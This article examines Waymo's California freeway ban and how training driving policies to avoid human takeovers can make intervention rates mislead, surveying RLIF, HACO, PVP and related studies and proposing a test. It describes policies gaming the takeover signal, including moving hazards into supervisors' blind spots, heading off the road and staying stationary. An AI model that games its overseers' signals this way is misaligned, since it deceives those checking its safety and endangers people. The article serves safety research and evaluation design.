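On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California banned Waymo's cars from state freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department as saying the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. It noted that the latest incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over the ones in May.

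Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling at the time, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A falling crash rate is compatible with the construction-zone incidents, which Waymo said involved no injuries or collisions. If so, they would not have added to the crash rate. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers surface streets, so it would not have shown a freeway problem either.

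Even a measure that included the incidents could have missed the problem. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and has 30 crashes. The next month it has 20 crashes, but its cars also enter five of the 1,000 freeway closures they encounter. Counting each entry as a crash would still give a total of 25, fewer than the month before. The new hazard occurs only once per 2 million miles of driving, but it occurs at one in every 200 closures, and the risk falls on the people working there.

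The ban concerned driverless operation, which California's test figures did not measure. Waymo's 174 disengagements came from cars on testing permits, and the reporting rule exempted commercial service. Public freeway rides also began less than three weeks before the reporting period ended. So the ban is not evidence that the 2025 count was wrong, but it shows why someone deciding whether cars can drive on freeways without a human driver should not rely on an average from supervised testing, most of which may have been on other roads.

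For a hazard like this, it is more useful to measure failures per closure a car meets, and the rule for clean records works for closures as well as miles. After a software fix, 300 error-free closures would still be compatible with a failure rate of one in 100. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 error-free closures, all with the same version of the software. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel, which could supply some of that evidence without exposing road workers to an unsupervised car. But whenever a specialist steers away from a closure before it is clear how the car would handle it, Waymo has to work out what would have happened or leave that closure out of the count.

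## How training a policy to avoid interventions can break the measure

When a developer trains a policy to avoid takeovers, training changes the policy in whatever way makes takeovers rarer, whether or not the driving becomes safer. The intervention rate can therefore keep falling after the driving has stopped getting safer.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Here the goal is a policy with few hazards, and the proxy is a low intervention rate.

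*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* describes four variants. In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a good score also selects for luck. Suppose a company tests ten versions of a policy for 10,000 miles each, and all ten have the same true rate as the earlier baseline programme, 14.5 takeovers per 10,000 miles. By chance alone, the version with the fewest takeovers will have about 9. If the company picks that version and publishes its result, it will report a 38 percent improvement that doesn't exist.

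In *causal* Goodhart, whoever relies on the metric changes it without changing the outcome it is meant to track, like a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them more. A company can lower its intervention rate this way by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over. *Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone with different goals, such as a company under pressure from public rankings.

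Training a policy to avoid interventions is mostly a case of *extremal* Goodhart, where a proxy works in ordinary conditions but fails in the unusual ones that optimisation produces. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. Similarly, a supervisor may catch most of the hazards that an early policy creates but far fewer of those that remain after the policy has trained on her takeovers.

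### How a takeover becomes a training signal

In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues taught a small electric car to follow a lane by rewarding the distance it covered before the safety driver took over. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed. A takeover ended the attempt, so the car could get no more reward from that attempt.

The test used the same 250-metre road where the car had trained. A car that only drove straight needed a takeover every 23 metres. After 35 attempts and 37 minutes of training, the learned policy averaged 143 metres per takeover. After 11 attempts and 15 minutes of training, a version that first compressed the camera images drove the whole road without a takeover.

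This was good evidence that a real car could learn from little more than its speed and its driver's takeovers, but weak evidence of safety. The car was limited to 10 km/h, and the researchers reported each method's best performance. By the earlier rule for clean records, 250 metres without a takeover excludes only takeover rates above about one per 83 metres.

The safety driver could also undo an attempt, which restored the network to its earlier state. Drivers did this when a takeover had nothing to do with bad driving, for example when someone else wanted to use the road. Undoing attempts keeps some needless takeovers out of training, but the driver has to recognise them.

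Luo and colleagues' method, RLIF, uses a penalty instead. When the supervisor intervenes, the robot's preceding step gets a reward of −1, and all other steps get 0. A reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest total reward, meaning the one with the fewest penalties.

The algorithm also penalizes earlier steps that led to the takeover. Luo and colleagues used a *discount factor* of 0.99 on their robot arm, which shrinks a penalty by 1 percent for each step between an action and the penalty. A bad move that reliably leads to a takeover 20 steps (two seconds) later still receives about 82 percent of the penalty.

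Training a policy to avoid interventions can work better than training it to copy the supervisor. A driver who takes over just before a collision will probably slam on the brakes, so a policy that imitates her learns to brake hard at the last moment. A policy that is penalized for interventions can learn not to get that close to a collision.

Other researchers also train policies to need less help. According to Cai and colleagues, the earlier methods EGPO and PVP use cost or value functions designed to reduce how often humans step in. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a real vehicle's takeover rate fell during training until the vehicle could complete its route alone.

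A car that never moves earns nothing under Kendall and colleagues' distance reward, but under RLIF's takeover penalty it gets the best possible score unless the supervisor intervenes because it is stuck. Training with a takeover penalty therefore depends on supervisors taking over from stalled robots, even though those takeovers make the intervention rate a worse measure of danger.

### What can lower the penalty

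The penalty falls whenever the supervisor takes over less often. A change in the policy can cause this in at least four ways:

- The policy creates fewer hazards.
- Its hazards shift towards kinds that the supervisor rarely notices.
- Its driving feels more comfortable, so the supervisor makes fewer precautionary takeovers.
- It avoids situations that it handles badly.

Given the same driving, the policy becomes safer only if there are fewer hazards. Passengers may value a smoother ride, but a car can approach a junction smoothly and still be going too fast to stop.

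A car that avoids hard situations can make safer trips but be less useful. Kendall and colleagues acknowledge that their reward might lead a car to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in the UK, which cross oncoming traffic. They suggest that future rewards could depend on the instruction the car receives, so that skipping a turn wouldn't increase its reward.

Suppose a certain kind of turn causes 3 takeovers per 10,000 miles, and the policy learns to drive around the block instead. The takeover rate falls by 3 per 10,000 miles, and the detour may well be safer, but trips take longer. The policy still can't make the turn, so the hazards return if roadworks close the detour.

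### Fewer takeovers and more missed hazards

This table uses invented numbers, all per 10,000 miles. The supervisor catches 95 percent of the visible hazards and 20 percent of the hard-to-see ones throughout.

| Stage | Visible hazards | Hard-to-see hazards | Precautionary takeovers | Intervention rate | All hazards | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 | 4 | 5 | 11.5 | 10 | 3.5 |
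| Partway through | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6.45 | 6 | 2.55 |
| After training | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3.15 | 7 | 4.85 |

Before training, the intervention rate is 6 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.2 + 5 = 11.5. After training, it is 1 × 0.95 + 6 × 0.2 + 1 = 3.15. The rate falls by 73 percent, but hazards fall by 30 percent, and missed hazards rise by 39 percent.

A visible hazard might be braking late for a red light, while a hard-to-see one might be passing a parked van too fast to stop if someone stepped out from behind it. On nearly every trip nobody steps out, so the supervisor sees a car driving normally.

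Training can favour this exchange because hard-to-see hazards lead to fewer penalties. On average, a visible hazard leads to 0.95 penalties, a hard-to-see one to 0.2, and a precautionary takeover to exactly 1. Replacing one visible hazard with four hard-to-see ones therefore reduces the expected penalties from those hazards from 0.95 to 0.8.

Such exchanges can easily happen in driving. A car that slows down beside every parked van protects pedestrians, but its supervisor may find it hesitant and take over. If the car learns to keep its speed, those takeovers stop, but the hard-to-see hazards increase.

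When the supervisor misses a hazard, the policy gets the same reward as it would for good driving, so training can reinforce the behaviour that caused the hazard. This can happen without the policy deceiving anyone or even representing the supervisor.

Training also makes the earlier correction for missed hazards unreliable, because the supervisor's overall detection rate falls, as it did in the example of obvious and subtle hazards. Here it falls from 0.65 to 0.31. An analyst who still used 0.65 would estimate (3.15 − 1)/0.65, or about 3.3 hazards, when the true number is 7.

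Whether training makes the policy safer without a supervisor depends on how often each kind of hazard would end in a crash. If both kinds are equally likely to, the trained policy would crash 30 percent less often without a supervisor, even though supervised testing has become more dangerous. If a tenth of the visible hazards and a quarter of the hard-to-see ones would end in a crash, the unsupervised policy would have 1.6 crashes per 10,000 miles both before and after training. If the share for visible hazards stayed at a tenth but more than a quarter of the hard-to-see ones would end in a crash, the unsupervised policy would crash more often after training than before.

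Testing the policy with the supervisor who helped train it is not an independent check, because the test has the same blind spots as the training signal. A different supervisor can help, but her intervention rate may be misleading too. If she caught 60 percent of the hard-to-see hazards and otherwise behaved like the first supervisor, her rate would fall from 13.1 before training to 5.55 afterwards, a drop of 58 percent.

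Comparing the two supervisors is more informative. The second would intervene 14 percent more often than the first before training, and 76 percent more often afterwards. This widening gap is a sign that the policy has adapted to the first supervisor, but it would not appear if both supervisors had the same blind spots.

### When optimising a proxy helps first and harms later

Partway through training, the policy in the table has fewer hazards of both kinds than at the start. If the company had stopped there, its policy would have been safer than the final one, assuming both kinds of hazard are equally severe. But the intervention rate would have been twice the final policy's, so a company that judged progress by takeovers would have kept training.

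Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this pattern in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses to reach a goal. They generated a true reward and proxies that differed from it by varying amounts. They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and tracked the true reward.

The true reward peaked and then declined in 19.3 percent of the experiments. This is not an estimate of how often this would happen with human supervisors, because the researchers generated the rewards at random, whereas a supervisor's mistakes follow patterns, and counted even small declines.

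They explain this geometrically, describing each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction through it. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the solid increases both rewards.

Once the policy reaches a face, it cannot go further in the same direction. Optimisation then continues along the face in whichever direction still increases the proxy, and this may reduce the true reward. In driving, better perception might at first reduce every kind of hazard. Later, the policy may be able to reduce takeovers further only by replacing visible hazards with hard-to-see ones.

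A flawed proxy produces this curve only if its error varies with the policy's behaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that differs from the true reward by a constant. That proxy ranks every option correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Similarly, if every possible policy drew exactly five precautionary takeovers per 10,000 miles, those takeovers would not distort training.

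*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger, so optimisation either has a single best stopping point or steadily raises or lowers the true reward. The result concerns ways of choosing a language model's outputs, and training a driving policy may not meet its conditions. Even if it did, finding the best stopping point would require some measure of the true reward.

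A bad reward can also hold training back without causing a reversal. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that if poor behaviour gets a mediocre proxy reward, learning can stall near that behaviour. A driving policy might get stuck this way if a poor habit led to fewer takeovers than its starting behaviour, but more than good driving would.

The risk also depends on how much the policy's behaviour has changed. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a traffic simulation in which optimising a proxy made cars stop indefinitely on on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. The proxy had matched the true reward in ordinary traffic, but not in situations that ordinary drivers rarely created.

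*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) derives a worst case from the correlation between the two rewards. In simplified form, with rewards in standard deviations under the original policy, it is:

worst-case change in true reward = *r*·*J* − √(1 − *r*²) · √(*D*² − *J*²)

Here *r* is the correlation under the original policy, *J* is the gain in the proxy, and *D* measures how far the new policy's behaviour differs from the original's. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and *J* is 1. If *D*² is 2, the true reward improves by at least 0.2. If *D*² is 5, it could fall by as much as 0.4. The same reduction in takeovers is therefore better evidence of improvement when the policy has changed less.

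*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where excessive optimisation of a measure is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. Frequent large gaps favour the strong form. This is a concern for driving because most missed hazards cause no harm, but a few could kill someone.

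Karwowski and colleagues propose stopping training early. As training continues, each further gain in the proxy usually requires a larger change in behaviour. Their method stops training when the gain per unit of change drops below a threshold, which depends on how far the proxy's direction might be from the true reward's.

The method prevented every decline in the experiments, but it lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It may also fail if the developer underestimates the proxy's error. In driving, the developer would need evidence other than takeovers to estimate that error.

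### The case for training on interventions

Luo and colleagues make a good case that training a policy to avoid interventions doesn't have to go wrong. If supervisors tend to intervene when the policy acts badly, avoiding interventions will improve the policy. Supervisors don't have to be expert drivers, since it is often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well.

Their proof uses the same intervention rule as their simulated experts. The supervisor judges the policy's action against a reference policy, which may be better than her own driving, and intervenes with probability *β* if the action is worse by more than a margin *δ*. The proof requires *β* to be above one half. It also assumes that her own policy and the reference policy are both among those that minimise interventions.

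Define a policy's shortfall as how much less true reward it earns than the best possible policy. For a policy that minimises interventions, Luo and colleagues prove that:

shortfall ≤ min(reference policy's shortfall, supervisor's shortfall) + *δε*/(1 − *γ*)

Here *γ* is the discount factor, and *ε* is how often the policy's actions differ from the supervisor's or how often they differ from the reference policy's, whichever is larger.

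In every situation, an acceptable action is less likely to cause an intervention than a bad one, so a policy that minimises interventions must act acceptably everywhere. An acceptable action can still be worse than the reference action by up to *δ*, and the last term adds up these small losses over time.

The guarantee depends on the smaller of the two shortfalls, so a supervisor with good judgement can train a policy to perform better than she does. The corresponding guarantee for imitation depends only on her own performance.

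Simulated experiments suggest that the supervisor's judgement about when to intervene matters. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues trained a two-legged walking robot with a supervisor who scored about 20 on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. The robot scored 103 when the supervisor's interventions followed a good estimate of each action's value, but 19 when she intervened at random. With estimates based on progressively weaker experts, it scored 67 and then 34.

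But human supervisors may not meet the assumption. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not fully represent real people. The people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study responded mainly to stalled progress, and some drivers on the test track did not respond.

The guarantee also assumes that *β* is the same in every situation. In the two-hazard example, the supervisor catches only 20 percent of the hard-to-see hazards, well below the required half. A low detection rate alone does not necessarily ruin the training. If passing a parked van too fast draws a takeover 20 percent of the time and passing it slowly never does, slowing down still minimises takeovers. But if the supervisor takes over from 30 percent of the slow passes because they seem hesitant, the penalty favours the dangerous fast passes.

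The main requirement is that dangerous actions draw more takeovers than the safe alternatives in every kind of situation, not just on average. Otherwise, training can teach the policy to choose dangerous actions in the situations where they don't.

Training may also end before the policy comes close to minimising interventions. At the start of the two-hazard example, hard-to-see hazards cause only 0.8 takeovers per 10,000 miles, so the policy gets one relevant penalty every 12,500 miles on average. Kendall and colleagues warn that the training signal weakens further as the policy improves and interventions become rarer.

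Even when all its assumptions hold, the guarantee limits only the average loss of reward and does not rule out rare disasters. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so a policy can earn at most 100. If *δ* is 0.5 and *ε* is 0.1, the last term allows a loss of 5. If a crash eliminated all the reward in one drive out of 1,000, the average would fall by at most 0.1, far less than the 5 allowed.

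A company can therefore have good reason to train a policy on takeovers even though the takeover rate may be a poor measure of the result. To find out whether the policy exploited the supervisor's blind spots, the company needs a measure that was not used in training, such as collisions in separate tests where nobody intervenes.

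## What experiments show when interventions and harm are measured separately

Several research groups have trained policies on human takeovers and then run the finished policies with nobody there to intervene. These tests measure outcomes that don't depend on a supervisor's decisions, such as crashes or completed tasks, so they can be compared with the intervention rate. Outcomes and intervention rates have usually improved together, with some clear exceptions. But most of the experiments were too short and too harmless to show what happens once a policy has learned its supervisor's blind spots.

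### An hour with a simulated car

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) introduced HACO, a method that trains a policy partly to reduce takeovers. A simulated car drove through 50 scenes with traffic, cones and other obstacles while one person supervised with a steering wheel. The policy learned to prefer the person's actions to its own and received a penalty at the first step of each takeover. The penalty ranged from 0, if the policy and the person were steering and accelerating in the same direction, to 2, if they were doing so in opposite directions.

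Over three runs of about 50 minutes each, people drove an average of 8,316 of the 30,000 steps, or 28 percent, and their share fell as training went on. In 50 new scenes without a supervisor, the trained policy reached its destination 83 percent of the time and had 0.79 crashes per trip. The policy had started with no driving skill, so the intervention rate and the policy's unsupervised performance improved together. But a human driver had only 0.16 crashes per trip, about a fifth as many.

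Another policy in the comparison, trained on a million steps with an explicit penalty for crashing, had 0.73 crashes per trip. Human takeovers and corrections therefore seem to have taught HACO about as much about safety as the crash penalty taught the other policy, with far fewer crashes during training (about 30, compared with about 2,760).

HACO's cars were also rather timid, driving slowly and often giving way at junctions. Li and colleagues attribute this to people slowing the car down when they took over. A policy that had learned to avoid takeovers by never hesitating would have been too bold instead.

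### Policies that exploited the takeover signal

Li and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed. Without the takeover penalty, the car drove straight for the edge of the road, because the policy had learned to value the good driving that followed when the person was forced to take over. When the car drove alone, it left the road and never reached its destination.

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025), a paper on the PVP method, describes a similar failure. In a preliminary experiment, the policy received a reward of 1 for each step under human control. It learned nothing useful, because it could collect the most reward by misbehaving constantly so that the human kept driving.

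A flat penalty of 1 for each takeover caused the opposite problem in Li and colleagues' experiment, and the car never left its starting point. They attribute this to human reaction time. If a person takes over half a second late, the policy is penalized for whatever it is doing by then, which may be correct. HACO's usual penalty is small in that case because the person and the policy already agree. Staying still may also have been the easiest way for the policy to avoid takeovers.

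The stationary car had 0.42 crashes per trip, about half as many as the full method, but it never completed a trip. Comparing the two policies on crashes alone would have favored the stationary car, so harm needs to be measured together with task completion.

These failures are good evidence that a policy can exploit the takeover signal from real people, although Li and colleagues ran some of these variants only once. But anyone would notice a car that heads for the kerb or stays where it is, so the failures do not show whether a policy can learn dangerous habits that its supervisor overlooks.

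### Fewer takeovers and more crashes

In the PVP experiments, five students with driving licences and video game experience supervised the policy in sessions of at most an hour. They took over whenever they saw danger, a traffic violation or anything they would not have done themselves. PVP gives the human's action a value of 1 and the policy's rejected action a value of −1, then spreads these values to earlier situations. As in Li and colleagues' work, the policy was tested in new scenes without a supervisor.

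The students trained policies with three control devices, for 40,000 steps each.

| Device | Steps under human control | Crashes during supervised training | Crashes per test trip | Test trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 26% | 12 | 1.54 | 81% |
| Gamepad | 19% | 21 | 1.31 | 92% |
| Keyboard | 37% | 76 | 0.90 | 86% |

The human drove about half as much with the gamepad as with the keyboard. When driving on its own, the policy trained with the gamepad crashed 46 percent more often but also completed more trips. Whether the lower intervention rate went with a better policy depends on whether one judges the policy by crashes or by completed trips.

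Crashes during supervised training predicted crashes without a supervisor no better than the intervention rate did. Ranking the devices by supervised crashes puts the wheel first and the keyboard last, the reverse of the ranking by crashes without a supervisor. With only three devices, chance would produce a complete reversal one time in six, and the paper reports variation only for the keyboard. The devices also changed how people drove, since gamepad users tended to push the stick to its limits. The table still shows that neither supervised measure can replace a test without a supervisor, but it doesn't prove that a lower intervention rate causes crashes.

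In another comparison, which used the keyboard throughout, the researchers stopped PVP from spreading values to earlier situations. The human drove slightly less, 34 percent of steps instead of 37, but the policy had 42 percent more crashes per trip and completed only 22 percent of its trips.

An independent measure of harm, such as a crash count, needs as careful a definition as a takeover does. The paper describes its crash count as the number of crashes per trip, but the simulator added one for every time step in contact, so a long scrape could count as several crashes.

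Results also varied widely between papers. HACO completed 83 percent of test trips in Li and colleagues' experiments, but only 36 percent when the PVP researchers ran it for longer, using a steering wheel. Differences in the people, settings and software may all have contributed. Each experiment involved only one or a few people, so it is hard to tell how much of a result comes from the method.

The PVP paper also proves an upper limit on the share of steps with an unwanted action during supervised training. In simplified form, the limit is *κ* + *εψ*, where *ψ* is the share of steps under human control, *ε* is how often the human acts wrongly while in control, and *κ* is the largest share of steps in which the supervisor lets an unwanted action pass.

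Suppose *κ*, the rate of missed actions, is 0.1 percent and *ε* is 1 percent. If human control falls from 37 to 19 percent of steps, the limit falls from 0.47 to 0.29 percent. But if *κ* rises to 0.3 percent over the same period, the limit becomes 0.49 percent, slightly worse than before. The proof treats *κ* as fixed, and the researchers state that they assume attentive supervisors. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a rise in missed actions, which an experiment would need to look for.

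### Supervisors that follow a program

Cai and colleagues compared AIM with other methods in the same driving simulator, using a trained neural network as the expert. Each method could use 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. In four of the methods, the expert drove 19 to 55 percent of the steps, but the resulting policies all completed 58 to 62 percent of test trips. With AIM, the expert drove 24 percent of the steps, and the resulting policy completed 82 percent of test trips. The intervention rate was therefore almost useless for ranking the policies.

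In a simpler task, where an agent crosses four rooms to reach a goal, AIM had the lowest intervention rate, 9 percent, and the highest success rate, 63 percent. But two other methods had the same intervention rate, 12 percent, and succeeded 20 and 34 percent of the time. Cai and colleagues trained every policy to copy the expert's actions, so neither experiment tests what happens when a policy learns to avoid interventions.

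A neural supervisor is useful for research because researchers can check what it would have done at every step, even when it did not intervene. Cai and colleagues used this to examine moments when the expert would have braked suddenly or turned sharply. As training went on, AIM's policy disagreed with the expert in a smaller share of these moments, and requests for help also fell.

But the expert also decided what counted as a mistake, and it failed to complete 16 percent of its own test trips. If a policy copied the expert's errors on those trips, it would agree with the expert perfectly, and only a separate outcome, such as a crash, would reveal the problem.

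Supervisors that follow a known value function have a similar limitation. Luo and colleagues used them in simulation to show that avoiding interventions can improve a separate task score, provided the supervisor judges actions well. Such a supervisor has only the blind spots its programmer gives it. Experiments with it can show how a training method responds to a given blind spot, but not which blind spots people have.

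### Robot arms with real people

None of Korkmaz and Bıyık's experiments on physical robots measured both an intervention rate and an independent outcome. In one, a single person supervised a robot arm as it learned to fit a block through a hole. The starting policy could not do the task, but after four rounds of three attempts each, the robot succeeded 80 percent of the time. The researchers give no intervention rate for this experiment.

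In a separate study, the ten participants rated the policies themselves. If they overlooked a fault while supervising, they could easily overlook it again while rating.

Teegavarapu and colleagues report both interventions and harm for their method, Q-OIL, which they developed after studying how people intervene. Q-OIL gives the policy a bonus for the human's corrective actions so that the policy explores them. The researchers leave this bonus out when estimating the value of earlier actions. Otherwise, the policy would also learn to value the mistakes that made the human step in, much as Li and colleagues' car learned to drive toward the edge of the road.

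Q-OIL was tested on a two-armed robot that started with a policy pretrained on large datasets. In one task, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. A comparison method needed human control for 25.2 percent of training steps and never completed the task in 30 test attempts. Q-OIL needed human control for 18.1 percent of steps and completed the task in half of the attempts. In the other task, the robot poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker. The comparison method needed human control for 23.8 percent of steps and succeeded 30 percent of the time, while Q-OIL needed it for 10.7 percent and succeeded 70 percent of the time.

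Fewer interventions went with better results in both tasks, but the coffee test had only ten attempts per method, so chance could explain that difference. The comparison shows that a more efficient training method can need fewer interventions and produce a better robot. Because both methods received a reward for completing the task and no penalty for interventions, it does not test whether success keeps rising when reducing interventions is the goal.

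Teegavarapu and colleagues included RLIF, which penalises the policy for causing an intervention, in experiments where four people supervised simulated robot arms. RLIF failed to learn the tasks within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available. A policy that has not yet learned to pick up an object is far from the stage where it might start to exploit its supervisor.

### What the missing failure is worth

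None of these studies isolates the predicted failure in a physical system. In the robot arm experiments, a mistake might mean a dropped pen, and the researchers measured success but not harm. Among the studies of real vehicles, Kendall and colleagues judged their car by the distance between takeovers. The vehicle in *From Learning to Mastery* learned to complete its route alone. Route completion is an independent outcome, but it leaves out dangers that happened to cause no harm.

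The lack of a clear divergence between takeovers and hazards is therefore weak evidence that none would occur. As in the earlier example with visible and hard-to-see hazards, the two may diverge only after the policy has stopped making most of its obvious mistakes. An experiment that ended before then would find fewer of both, whether or not they would diverge later. Simulated cars that still crash about once per trip are probably at this early stage.

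Two common research practices make a late decline even harder to find. The first is reporting results from the best version saved during training, as the PVP researchers and Cai and colleagues both do. If a policy started to exploit its supervisor after that version was saved, the published result would not show the damage. The second is running short tests. If a learned behavior causes a crash once in 500 trips, a test of 50 trips has about a 90 percent chance of missing it.

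The experiments suggest that early in training, when a policy makes many obvious mistakes, learning from human takeovers can quickly produce a much better policy. They provide little evidence about a test car that already drives for weeks between takeovers.

### An experiment that could find it

A small delivery robot in a closed yard would be enough to test for the failure without endangering anyone. The robot would drive past cardboard vans at walking speed, and foam dummies on rails could roll out from behind them. During training, a dummy would appear on only one pass in a hundred, so a robot that passed the vans too fast would nearly always appear to be driving normally. Its supervisors would take over whenever they thought it necessary.

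The researchers would train ten policies with a penalty for each takeover and ten more to copy the supervisors' corrections, with no penalty. All 20 would start from the same policy and receive the same amount of training. Training would continue well after takeovers became rare, and the researchers would save each policy at five stages.

They would then test every saved version in two ways. First, supervisors who had never seen the robot would watch the versions in random order without knowing which was which. Second, the robot would drive with no supervisor while dummies rolled out at random on half the passes, and sensors on the dummies would record each hit and its speed. No result from either test could influence the training.

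At each stage, the original supervisors would also watch the earliest version of the policy again, mixed in with the current one. If they took over from the earliest version less often than before, they would have become more trusting or less attentive, and part of the fall in takeovers would be due to that change rather than to the policy.

The table gives the likeliest explanation for each pattern among the policies trained with the penalty, assuming that the original supervisors have not changed.

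| Takeovers by the original group | Takeovers by the fresh group | Dummies hit without a supervisor | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Fall | Fall | The policy has become safer |
| Fall | Fall much less | Stay level or rise | The policy has adapted to the original group |
| Fall | Fall | Rise | The policy has moved into blind spots that both groups share |

A rise in hits would support the Goodhart explanation only if the policies trained without a penalty did not show the same rise. If they did, the cause might be long training in one small yard. The third pattern is the most important to look for, because no comparison of human supervisors would reveal it.

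The test would need far more attempts than the robot studies used. The researchers would need about 550 appearances of a dummy at each of two stages to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 4 to 8 hits per 100 appearances. Spread over ten policies, that is 55 appearances each per stage, although large differences between the policies would raise the number needed. Five stages and two training methods would take 5,500 appearances, or 11,000 passes. At a minute per pass, this is about 183 hours of driving, which is a lot for a student project but little for a company that tests cars.

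Researchers could start in a simulator by hiding the dummies from a simulated supervisor and checking whether training with a takeover penalty makes the robot pass the vans faster. If it does, that would show that the training method can exploit a blind spot, and researchers could then test whether people have the same one.

### Keeping the test separate from training

Developers can separate their tests from training without waiting for this experiment. The people who supervise training should not be the only ones who judge the result, and the final test should use situations that the policy has not practised. If a team uses the same crash test every week to choose the best version, the score will start to overstate how safe the chosen policies are. The team can use one set of tests for weekly decisions and keep another for the version it intends to release.

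A report on a policy trained with takeovers should give the intervention rate, the harm the policy causes without a supervisor and the share of tasks completed, all for the same version. It should also include results for the versions saved after the best one, to show whether further training made the policy worse.

Testing without a supervisor is easy in a simulator and often reasonable on a closed track or with a slow, light robot. On a public road, the supervisor has to stay until there is strong evidence that the car can drive safely alone. In the meantime, the developer can replay takeovers in simulation and search the rest of the driving for close calls where nobody intervened. The people or programs that do this search should have no part in training, or they may miss the same hazards that the policy has learned to create without triggering a takeover.
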